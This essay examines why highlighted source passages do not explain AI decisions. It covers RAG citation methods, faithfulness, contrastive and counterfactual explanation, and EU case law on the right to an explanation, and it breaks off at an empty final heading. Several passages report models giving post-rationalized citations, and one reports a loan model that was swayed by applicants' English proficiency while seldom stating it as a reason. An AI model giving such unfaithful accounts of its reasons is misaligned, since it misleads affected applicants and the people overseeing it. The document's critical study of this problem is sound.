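# Explaining AI decisions to users: why source passages are not enough, and what a satisfactory explanation requires

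## What a highlighted passage shows and what it leaves out

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write new text. Organisations use them to answer questions about documents and to recommend decisions, including decisions about people. Because these models can write fluent sentences that are false, many products show a source passage, which is text the system cites or highlights as support, next to the output. A reader can compare the two and reject the output if they disagree.

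A highlighted passage that agrees with a system's output is useful evidence that the output is correct, but it does not show how the system reached that output or what would have changed it. Although this omission hardly matters to someone looking up a date, it is serious for someone whose loan application a system has recommended refusing.

### How the passage gets there

These passages usually come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents and a language model writes its answer with them in its prompt. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, divide the procedure into indexing and generation. Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software cuts the documents into short segments called chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, chosen so that chunks with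 similar meanings get similar numbers. A database stores the lists. During generation, the same embedding model converts the user's question into numbers, and the database returns the few chunks whose numbers are closest. Software places those chunks in the prompt with the question, and the language model writes a response.

Their worked example is a question about how much a company's revenue grew from 2023 to 2024. The search returns one chunk giving revenue of $8 million in 2023, another giving $10 million in 2024, and an irrelevant one about the company's headquarters in Zurich. The system answers that revenue rose by 25%. The first two chunks support that figure, but neither contains it, because the model did the arithmetic internally.

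Working systems add refinements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a keyword index alongside the numerical one, so the search also finds exact matches such as reference numbers. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes an optional step that re-ranks the chunks, since closeness in meaning is only a rough sign of relevance. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) writes the last stage as y = G(τ, q, C), where the model G produces the answer y from an instruction τ, the user's question q and the retrieved chunks C. The search may miss relevant chunks, so C can be incomplete. The answer also depends on what G learned in training, which highlighted passages cannot show.

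In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out that standard RAG needs an extra mechanism to refer back to its documents. Some systems have the model write citation markers as it answers. Others produce the answer first and then search for evidence for each claim. Markers inside the text are the most common style, appearing in 62% of the studies, while some systems colour the matching words or insert verbatim quotations.

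Commercial products differ in the same way. *RAG Citations*, documentation from the language model company Cohere, describes a default mode in which the model writes its whole answer and then adds citations to parts of it. A "fast" mode inserts citations as the model writes. The documentation presents these as appearing when the model uses a document, but a citation's position does not prove that the model used the document it cites.

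Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a tool that separates the two steps further. It compares any text, including text that a person wrote, with a set of reference texts, and returns citations and a support score between 0 and 1. The check is fairly strict. A sentence naming Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as the stars of *Titanic* gets no citation because only half of it is true. But if someone wrote a correct sentence about the film from memory, the tool would still cite a reference text that the writer had never seen, so this kind of citation cannot show where the sentence came from.

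*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls citations unfaithful by design when a separate search finds them after the answer is written. Citations that a model writes together with its answer are more likely to reflect how it produced that answer, but they may not.

### One refusal and three questions

In a hypothetical case, a lender's language-model assistant recommends refusing a 10,000-euro loan and highlights the sentence "Applicants must have stable income" in the lender's policy. The applicant changed jobs four months ago and was overdrawn in five of the last six months.

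Two people have an interest in this output. The applicant is the affected person, the one whom the decision concerns. The loan officer is the professional user, who receives the recommendation and decides whether to follow it. Either of them might ask:

- Is this output right?
- Why did the system produce it?
- What would have to change for a different result?

The highlighted sentence only partly helps the officer judge whether the refusal is right. It gives the officer a rule to check the application against, but a refusal also requires a fact about the applicant and a judgement that this fact amounts to unstable income. Four months in a new job might count. The overdrafts fit the rule less well, since a person can have a steady salary and still spend more than it every month.

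The highlighted sentence doesn't show why the assistant recommended refusal. The job change may have decided it, or the overdrafts, or both together, or something else in the file. The applicant also can't tell from the sentence what to do before applying again, including whether more time in the new job would be enough, whether the account would have to stay in credit and for how long, or whether a smaller loan would have been approved.

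*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls sources that support an output corroborative, and observes that they are independent of the model, since they would support the same output equally well if a different model had produced it. Suppose the lender tried two assistants, and one recommended refusing the loan because of the job change and the other because of the overdrafts. Both could highlight the same policy sentence, and nobody could tell from the highlight which assistant had relied on which reason. *ContextCite* (2024) uses the word contributive for sources that cause a model to generate a statement, and these are the sources that help explain why the model generated it.

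Support is evidence that an output is correct, whether or not the system used that evidence. An explanation of a decision is an account of what led the system to produce that output rather than another.

Legal writing makes a related distinction between explanation and justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), drawing on work by Malgieri, defines an explanation as identifying the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification as also showing why the decision is right and just. On that view, a justification includes an explanation, so the policy sentence alone would also be an incomplete justification because it leaves out the factors.

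People mistake highlights for explanations partly because everyday speech uses "explanation" both for what supports an answer and for why it was given. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) follows everyday usage in calling the supporting details in a model's response an "explanation", but notes that these details describe why the answer is correct, and not necessarily why the model gave it. People do something similar when they make up good reasons for a choice afterwards, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) remarks that we do not generally accept such rationalizations as adequate explanations.

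### Support and influence can come apart

The policy sentence may or may not support the refusal, and it may or may not have influenced it. That leaves four possibilities.

| | The sentence influenced the refusal | The sentence did not influence the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **It supports the refusal** | The assistant applied the income rule to the recent job change, and the rule fits. | The overdrafts produced the refusal. The assistant then attached an income rule that happens to fit the job change. |
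| **It does not support the refusal** | The assistant counted the overdrafts as unstable income, which the rule does not cover. | Something else produced the refusal, and the income rule does not fit the applicant anyway. |

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the same four cases with a question about the capital of Germany. They call a citation correct when the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful when the passage also causally influenced the statement. Only the top left cell of the table meets both conditions. The top right cell shows post-rationalization, in which the system produces an answer first and then attaches a passage that agrees with it.

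The officer sees the same screen in all four cases. They can work out which row of the table applies by reading the policy and the file carefully, but not which column, because the column depends on what happened inside the system.

The right-hand column also matters in practice. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still available. The matching words seem to have been enough to change the citation.

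van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model with about eight billion parameters. They ran it on short factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped internal signals between the two runs to see which of them switched the citation on or off. The decision to cite leaned heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name occurred in both the question and the document. They conclude that citing may run alongside answering as a separate process. This is a single small model working on simple questions, so the result does not carry over automatically to a lender's assistant. It does show that a citation can look like the end of a chain of reasoning without being one. How often this happens is a matter for tests that alter the passages and watch what the system does.

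### Looking up a fact and deciding about a person

For some tasks, a highlighted passage is almost enough. Suppose a user asks a system when a contract ends, and it returns the date with the relevant clause highlighted. The user reads the clause and finds the date there. Almost nothing remains to explain. The answer is that date because the contract gives it, and a contract with a different date should have led to a different answer. If the model took the date from a cover letter instead, few users would mind as long as the clause confirmed it.

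Anthropic's *Citations*, documentation for its Claude models, describes how to do this kind of extraction with a separate citation for each value. It also advises developers to check that every value has a citation, since the software does not guarantee one. The search could also miss a later amendment that changed the date, so even here the highlight confirms what one clause contains but not that the clause is current.

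A decision about a person is different because the answer is not written down anywhere. The lender's policy predates the application and does not contain the refusal. Reaching a decision means combining the policy's rules with facts about the applicant, weighting each fact and setting a threshold between acceptance and refusal. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a sample refusal letter that gives an estimated 70% likelihood of credit risk, against a threshold of 25%. The most important factor was the repayment period of 48 months, compared with an average of around 18 for approved applicants. The balance of the applicant's current account also counted against approval, while the credit history slightly offset the other risks. The letter suggests a much shorter loan. A language model wrote the letter, so it may not match the underlying calculation, but it does address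 why the lender refused and what might change the result. Quoting the lender's policy would not have supplied any of those figures unless the policy happened to state them.

Some influences on a decision would never appear in a policy. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a loan test in which a language model received the same application in flawless and in error-laden English. In one pair, with a credit score of 584, both responses noted the low score but reached opposite decisions. The score cannot explain the difference, so highlighting a rule about credit scores would have pointed the reader to the wrong cause. The average effect was small, at 0.035 in favour of proficient English, but the model mentioned language proficiency in only 1.0% of cases. A reader of its stated reasons would almost never have learned of this effect.

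A highlighted passage also explains more when the rule is specific. If a policy sets a minimum age and the system only applies that rule, the highlighted rule and the applicant's date of birth explain a refusal quite well. A rule such as "Applicants must have stable income" explains less, because it contains no number and nothing on the screen indicates that it was the only consideration.

### Trust, reliance and justified trust

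The officer and the applicant need different things from an explanation. The officer has to decide whether to follow this particular recommendation, so its correctness matters most, and reasons help mainly because they can expose a mistake. The applicant cannot overrule the assistant and needs grounds to contest the refusal or something to act on. A prompt template for consumer messages in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) reflects the applicant's needs by instructing the model, when it denies a loan, to list the main reasons in plain language and suggest specific steps for next time. The applicant's legal right to an explanation is a separate matter.

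The officer and the applicant may also come to trust the assistant. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which people can report when asked. Reliance is acting on the system's output. An officer who reports serious doubts about the assistant but still signs every refusal it recommends has low trust and high reliance. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong. The applicant has no recommendation to follow, so their trust matters more to whether they accept the refusal or challenge it.

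An explanation should produce justified trust, not just more trust. Justified trust is higher where the system is right and lower where it is wrong, and the corresponding behaviour is called appropriate reliance. Wallat and colleagues argue that citations can produce justified trust only if they are faithful to the process behind the answer. That seems too strict for simple look-ups, since a user who has read the contract clause has good grounds for accepting the date however the model found it. Their argument is much stronger for the loan, because the assistant could highlight the same policy sentence beside a sound refusal and an unsound one. If the officer's confidence rises equally in both cases, the officer trusts the assistant more but is no better at telling when to follow it.

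## What makes an explanation satisfactory

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) propose that an explainable system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process. This explanation should be understandable to its intended audience and correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence is high enough.

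NIST deliberately sets a low bar for what counts as an explanation. Any evidence or support will do, so the policy sentence highlighted beside the loan refusal would qualify, and the other principles have to do the sorting. None of them requires an answer to the particular question a person is asking, or a way to act on that answer. With those two requirements added, a satisfactory explanation has to pass five tests:

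- It is faithful to the decision.
- It answers why the system reached this decision rather than another.
- It is selective enough for its reader to understand.
- It lets the person check, contest or change something.
- It states its limits.

### Faithful to the decision

The philosopher Carl Hempel, who set out his view with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and particular facts. A lender's rule is not a law of nature, but a derivation of the loan refusal could take the same form:

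1. The assistant recommends refusing anyone who has been in a job for under six months and was overdrawn in more than three of the last six.
2. This applicant has been in the job for four months and was overdrawn in five of the last six.
3. Therefore the assistant recommends refusing this applicant.

If the assistant really works this way, the derivation is a good explanation. But a derivation can be valid and still miss the cause. Suppose the lender sends a particular letter to everyone it refuses and to nobody else. Anyone who knows that the applicant received the letter can derive that the lender refused the loan, but the letter did not cause the refusal, because it came afterwards. Philosophers usually make this point with a flagpole: we can calculate its height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller,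 2017), a review of over 250 social science publications, reports that most researchers no longer accept the deductive model as a theory of everyday explanation.

So an explanation has to give the causes that operated in this decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, and plausible if people find it convincing. A correct argument for an answer supports the answer but may not show how the model reached it, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Camburu against confusing such an argument with a faithful explanation.

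Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An implausible one might at least make the judge suspicious. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

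People cannot detect unfaithfulness by reading the explanation because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also warn against treating better decisions by users as proof of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones would appear with correct outputs, but the highlights would reveal nothing about the model's reasons. Such highlights could even produce justified trust, so trust and faithfulness need separate tests.

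We can't expect an explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and ranges of inputs. In practice, the lender's explanation should hold for this applicant and for people with similar files.

### Why this rather than that

Another problem with Hempel's account is that people can use the same words to ask different questions. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the right answer depends on the alternatives the asker has in mind and the kind of reason that interests them. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning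 on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do either.

The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". His Difference Condition requires the explainer to give a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Suppose the applicant's colleague started at the same employer on the same day, applied for the same loan and got it. The job change cannot explain why the lender treated them differently, because both of them changed jobs. The overdrafts might explain it if the colleague had none.

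A refused applicant could have any of several contrasts in mind. Miller reports a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber that distinguishes contrasts within one case, between two cases, and between two times. Applied to the loan, these become:

- Why did the assistant recommend refusal rather than approval?
- Why did it recommend refusing me and approving my colleague?
- Why did it recommend refusal this year when it recommended approval last year?

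The answers may differ. The overdrafts could distinguish the applicant from the colleague, while the job change could distinguish this year from last year.

A contrast also makes a decision easier to explain. One of Miller's examples is a program that sorts images of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why the program labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider, the explainer only has to point out that the animal has six legs, not eight. A full explanation of the label would also have to cover the eyes, wings and stinger.

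People often leave the foil unstated, but what they expected gives a clue to it. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) notes that people ask such questions when they are surprised and had expected something else. The applicant who asks "Why did you refuse?" probably expected approval on the terms requested. A loan officer who asks the same question might have expected the assistant to refer the case to a specialist, and would need a different answer. Reading the question as "Why did you refuse rather than not refuse?" helps little, because a proper answer would then have to include all the causes, as Lipton showed.

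Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber think that some questions, especially ones asked out of curiosity, have no hidden foil. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher Ruben's objection that traditional theories can already handle contrasts. Neither objection matters much for the loan, because the applicant asked for money and did not get it, so there is a contrast whichever theory is right.

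### Selective enough to understand

Even a single decision has more causes than anyone could list. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) argues that explanations are always incomplete, drawing on Mackie's definition of a cause. Mackie defines a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. The cause was not enough by itself, and a different set of conditions could have produced the same result. For example, the overdrafts might have led to refusal only in combination with the new job and the size of the loan, while a recent bankruptcy might have led to refusal without any of them. A complete account would cover every such combination and explain how the model came to treat them that way.

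Miller finds that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event, and usually pick one or two causes as the explanation. He therefore separates finding causes from explaining, and argues that extracting a causal chain from a model and showing it to a layperson does not necessarily explain anything. The EU's Court of Justice has likewise held that a complex formula alone is not a sufficient explanation.

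The choice of causes depends on the reader. Miller describes explanation as social because explainers fit what they say to what they think the other person already believes. The loan officer knows the lender's policy, so quoting it adds little, but the applicant may never have seen it. Miller also finds that people are more satisfied with causes than with statistics. If the lender tells the applicant only that people with similar files often miss payments, the applicant is likely to ask why those people miss them.

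### Something to check, contest or change

An explanation can pass all the tests so far and still be useless. Suppose the lender truthfully tells the applicant that the assistant recommended refusal because their risk score was 61 and the limit was 60. This explanation is faithful and short, and it shows why the assistant recommended refusal rather than approval. But the applicant can't act on it without knowing which facts produced the score.

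People usually want explanations for a purpose. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations so they can predict and control what happens. Phillips and colleagues say in their conclusion that meaningful and accurate explanations let people adapt their behaviour or appeal a decision, although they don't make this one of their principles.

In the loan case, the officer could check the five overdrawn months against the bank statements. The applicant could contest the refusal by showing that two of the overdrafts were the bank's mistake, or could try to keep the account in credit before applying again. To know what to change before applying again, the applicant needs a counterfactual, a statement of which change in the inputs would have produced a different decision. The report by Phillips and colleagues gives the everyday example of someone who would have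 caught a train if they had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier.

Some decisions rest on facts that the person can't change. A loan applicant below the minimum age can only wait, but can still check that the lender has the right date of birth. Requiring every explanation to show the person how to get approved would therefore be too strict. An explanation should at least give them a fact or rule they can verify or dispute.

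### Limits on the system and on the explanation

Phillips and colleagues illustrate a system's limits with a program that identifies birds. If a user gives it a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry to identify the species, it should report that the image quality is too low. Similarly, a lender's AI assistant designed for salaried employees should refer a self-employed applicant to a person, or at least warn the loan officer that it was not designed for such cases.

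The explanation has its own limits. The lender may be confident that the overdrafts mattered most but unsure how many would have been acceptable. It may have examined how the assistant responds when one fact changes, but not when several change together. If an explanation is faithful only for some cases, its readers need to know which ones.

A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't pass this test. The same notice appears beside correct and incorrect outputs, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. A specific warning, such as "The assistant could not read one of the bank statements," helps the officer decide what to check.

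### Where the tests conflict

The most obvious conflict is between completeness and readability. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed explanation may be accurate but hard to understand, while a short one may be easy to understand but incomplete. They give the example of a neuroscience professor who explains a finding in technical detail to a colleague, in less detail to a student, and differently again to friends. They also discuss tornado warnings, which give almost no reasons but work well because everyone has to act quickly.

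An explanation can leave out causes and still be faithful. If the overdrafts alone made the difference between refusal and approval, the lender can omit a dozen minor factors. But if the overdrafts mattered only because the applicant had also changed jobs, leaving that out would mislead the applicant, who might wrongly conclude that the overdrafts would have led to refusal even without the job change. A lender can ease the conflict between brevity and faithfulness by giving a short explanation first and the details on request.

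Faithfulness can also conflict with usefulness to the applicant. The most influential factor may be one that the applicant cannot change or that embarrasses the lender, so the lender may be tempted to give a less influential one that sounds more helpful. Openness also carries a risk for the lender. Phillips and colleagues note that several explanations combined could expose proprietary details of a system.

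Explanations can also serve the explainer's interests. Miller accepts that if the aim is to generate trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. That seems wrong for decisions about people. An applicant who accepted such an explanation might spend months fixing something that never mattered, and their trust would be unjustified. When the tests conflict, faithfulness should come first, because checking a decision, contesting it or changing one's circumstances only helps if it addresses the real reasons.

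### The highlighted sentence under the five tests

The assistant's highlighted sentence was "Applicants must have stable income". It does badly on most of the tests.

| Test | What the sentence provides | What a satisfactory explanation would add |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the decision | A rule that the assistant may or may not have applied | Evidence that the rule affected the recommendation |
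| Why refusal rather than approval | Nothing, since the same rule covers approved applicants | The facts that separate this file from one the assistant would approve |
| Selective enough to understand | One clear sentence, but no facts about the applicant | The one or two facts that mattered most |
| Lets the person check, contest or change something | Policy wording that the officer can look up | A fact to verify, and a change that would have altered the result |
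| States its limits | Nothing | Whether other factors counted, and how sure the lender is |

The contrast test shows most clearly why quoting the lender's policy can never be enough. The same policy applies to every applicant, so it cannot explain why the lender refuses some and approves others.

Suppose the lender had run the assistant on altered copies of the file and found that the overdrafts made the difference. It could then write:

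> The assistant recommended refusal because your account was overdrawn in five of the last six months. It would have recommended approval if your account had been overdrawn in two months or fewer and nothing else had been different. Your new job did not change the result. You can tell us if our record of your overdrafts is wrong. We checked these two factors one at a time, so we cannot rule out that other factors also mattered.

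This explanation is still short, and it gives the applicant a reason to look at their bank statements. The applicant cannot tell from the wording whether it is faithful. That depends on the lender's tests, and a lender could write an equally convincing letter without running any.

### Why feeling satisfied is a poor test

It might seem simpler to ask people whether an explanation satisfied them. The trouble is that people are poor judges of how well they understand things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in a series of experiments, and called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

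1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, with the causes connected in a chain.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
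5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Participants rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations, because trying to write down the steps showed them how much they could not fill in. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Researchers have since found the same overestimate in experts and children. In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) sums up the finding by saying that people understand the world in far less detail than they think.

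Psychologists disagree about the cause. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. A loan officer who uses the assistant every day could easily mistake knowing how to use it for knowing why it recommends refusals.

Rozenblit and Keil measured people's confidence in what they thought they already knew, rather than in an explanation they had just received. But people may also overestimate their understanding after receiving an explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that people who watch explainer videos are particularly prone to this. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of understanding could grow when people believe a source's shallow explanation is deep. An official-looking policy quotation might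 well have this effect, though that is an inference from research on other subjects.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that the two often do not match. Satisfaction questionnaires measure only the sense of understanding. A more informative test is to ask the officer what the assistant would recommend if the applicant had been overdrawn only once, and then run that case to check the answer. Phillips and colleagues describe several studies that test people this way, by having them predict a system's output for a new or altered input.

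### The double-standard objection

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that demands like these hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.

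Good evidence shows that people explain themselves badly. Phillips and colleagues review experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants misremember which option they chose and then give reasons for choices they never made. Other research suggests that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards, much as a system does when it post-rationalizes. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the public's greater unease about algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how humans decide. If they are right, the double standard comes partly from the illusion of explanatory depth.

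The second premise is weaker. If a loan officer cannot give the real reasons for a refusal, the applicant has a complaint against the officer, and replacing the officer with an equally opaque assistant does not resolve it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. The loan example suggests two reasons they could be right. First, one assistant can apply the same hidden reason to thousands of applications, whereas different officers make different mistakes. Second, it is reasonable to ask more of a machine where more is possible, and the lender can rerun the assistant with one fact changed, which it can't do with an officer who remembers the first file.

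Zerilli and colleagues are right, though, that an explanation doesn't have to be perfect. A loan applicant doesn't need a record of all the AI's calculations, just as they wouldn't need a scan of a human loan officer's brain.

### The accuracy-first objection

The philosopher Alex John London raised a different objection in a 2019 essay on black-box decisions in medicine, arguing that proven accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism is still uncertain. They have also adopted treatments that had convincing theories behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. On his view, insisting on explainable systems could harm patients if less explainable ones made better diagnoses.

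This argument is strong where researchers can test a system against what later happened to patients. A patient with a suspicious scan gains more from a reliable diagnosis than from a clear account of an unreliable one. But accuracy and clarity do not always conflict. Phillips and colleagues report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's position that models people can read directly are often no less accurate. Accuracy figures are also averages over the patients in a study. The doctor has to decide whether a particular patient resembles them, and for that the doctor needs to know the limits of even a well-tested system.

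The argument is harder to apply to the loan. A lender can see which of its borrowers repaid, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it is hard to prove that its refusals were accurate. Even an applicant who was likely to default could object if the lender had used a fact it had no right to consider, and would need to know the real reasons for the refusal to find out whether it had.

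## What the law entitles a person to be told

An applicant who is refused credit can often demand the lender's real reasons. How much they learn depends on where they applied and, in the European Union, on how much of the decision the AI assistant made. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an explanation of how an automated decision used the person's data. US federal credit law requires the lender to name its main reasons for refusing. A lender can't meet either duty just by quoting its policy.

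Under either system, the lender has to ask whether the rule applies, what it must tell the applicant and when, and what it may withhold.

### Whether the assistant made the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. So a lender that refuses a loan has to work out whether Article 22 covers the refusal before it knows whether it owes the applicant this explanation.

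The GDPR's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the regulation covers. Our lender's case is harder because a loan officer stands between the assistant and the applicant. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed it to a bank, which decided whether to lend, so one could argue that the agency itself made no decision.

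The CJEU (2023) rejected that argument. It held that Article 22 applies when three conditions are met:

- There is a decision.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing.
- It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that when a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the agency could reply that it had not made the decision, and the bank generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

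This is settled for scores from an outside agency, but applying it to a lender's own assistant takes some interpretation, because the lender both runs the assistant and employs the officer. Still, an officer who signs every refusal the assistant recommends relies on it at least as heavily as the bank relied on SCHUFA's score. To show that its officers really decide, a lender would need evidence, such as how often they depart from the assistant's recommendation. If they often do, Article 22 probably does not apply. The lender might still owe an explanation, because Article 15(1)(h) requires one "at least" for Article 22 decisions, and it is unclear how much further the duty extends.

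If Article 22 does apply, the lender also needs a legal ground for automating the decision, because the CJEU reads the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

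The European Commission has proposed loosening these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that the proposal would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) also criticises the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. But the member states may not accept the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the changes to Article 22 appear to have been removed in the Council's discussions. Negotiators could still restore them, and the existing Article 22 applies until an amendment takes effect.

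### The phone contract at 10 euros a month

The leading judgment on what the explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), delivered on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month because the customer, known in the case as CK, had failed an automated credit assessment by the credit assessment specialist Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

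CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved in her score. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets meant it owed her nothing more. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The company had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, but the court found that she could not tell from this how it had arrived at her score.

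CK still did not get her explanation. The ruling was final, but the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had provided nothing further since the ruling. CK sued again. Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
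- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's account. She had good reason to check it, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" had to include, whether CK must be able to verify it, and what to do about trade secrets.

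### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU first compared the GDPR's language versions. Where the English version has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese use words for "useful", the Romanian uses a word for "relevant", and others stress importance. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then reasoned that people need the information because they cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

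The Court of Justice of the EU concluded that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, and lawyers had disagreed about whether the right existed. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result.

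The word "actually" in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a clear and convincing account of a calculation that Dun & Bradstreet did not use would not meet it. If the profiling differed from the account CK received, the company has to explain the difference and how the actual profiling reached its result.

Handing over the algorithm is not enough either, because the CJEU held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The expert's list alone would therefore not have met the duty, although a court could still order an organisation to disclose items on it. The CJEU added that complexity does not relieve an organisation of its duty to explain. That duty is hard to meet for a lender whose assistant runs on a large language model, because nobody can read the reasons for the model's output directly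 from its billions of numbers. The case concerned credit scoring, not language models, but nothing in the court's reasoning suggests an exception for them.

Under the provisional English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but the addition fits the rest of the judgment, since a list of data alone would not explain a procedure. A careful lender would therefore explain both which data it used and how it used them.

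### Whether the lender must say what would change the result

The CJEU also wrote that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This kind of explanation is called a counterfactual. For example, a loan applicant could be told how many fewer overdrafts would have led to approval.

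*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), Recent-ECL's commentary on the case, says the explanation must contain a counterfactual. That goes further than the judgment, in which the CJEU said only that a counterfactual "could" be sufficient and left the assessment to the national court. A lender may therefore explain the decision in another way. But a counterfactual is the only form of explanation that the CJEU described as potentially sufficient, and a lender that gives an accurate one is fairly likely to meet the requirement.

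The judgment is less helpful on how a person can check what they receive. CK can see the personal data behind her assessment under the general right of access in Article 15, and can obtain the credit profile if Dun & Bradstreet withheld it. A loan applicant could use the same right to find overdrafts that were the bank's mistake, but would find it much harder to verify that the lender's explanation matches what its assistant did. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's proposal to compare scores, and offered CK no other method.

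### When it is due and what the lender may withhold

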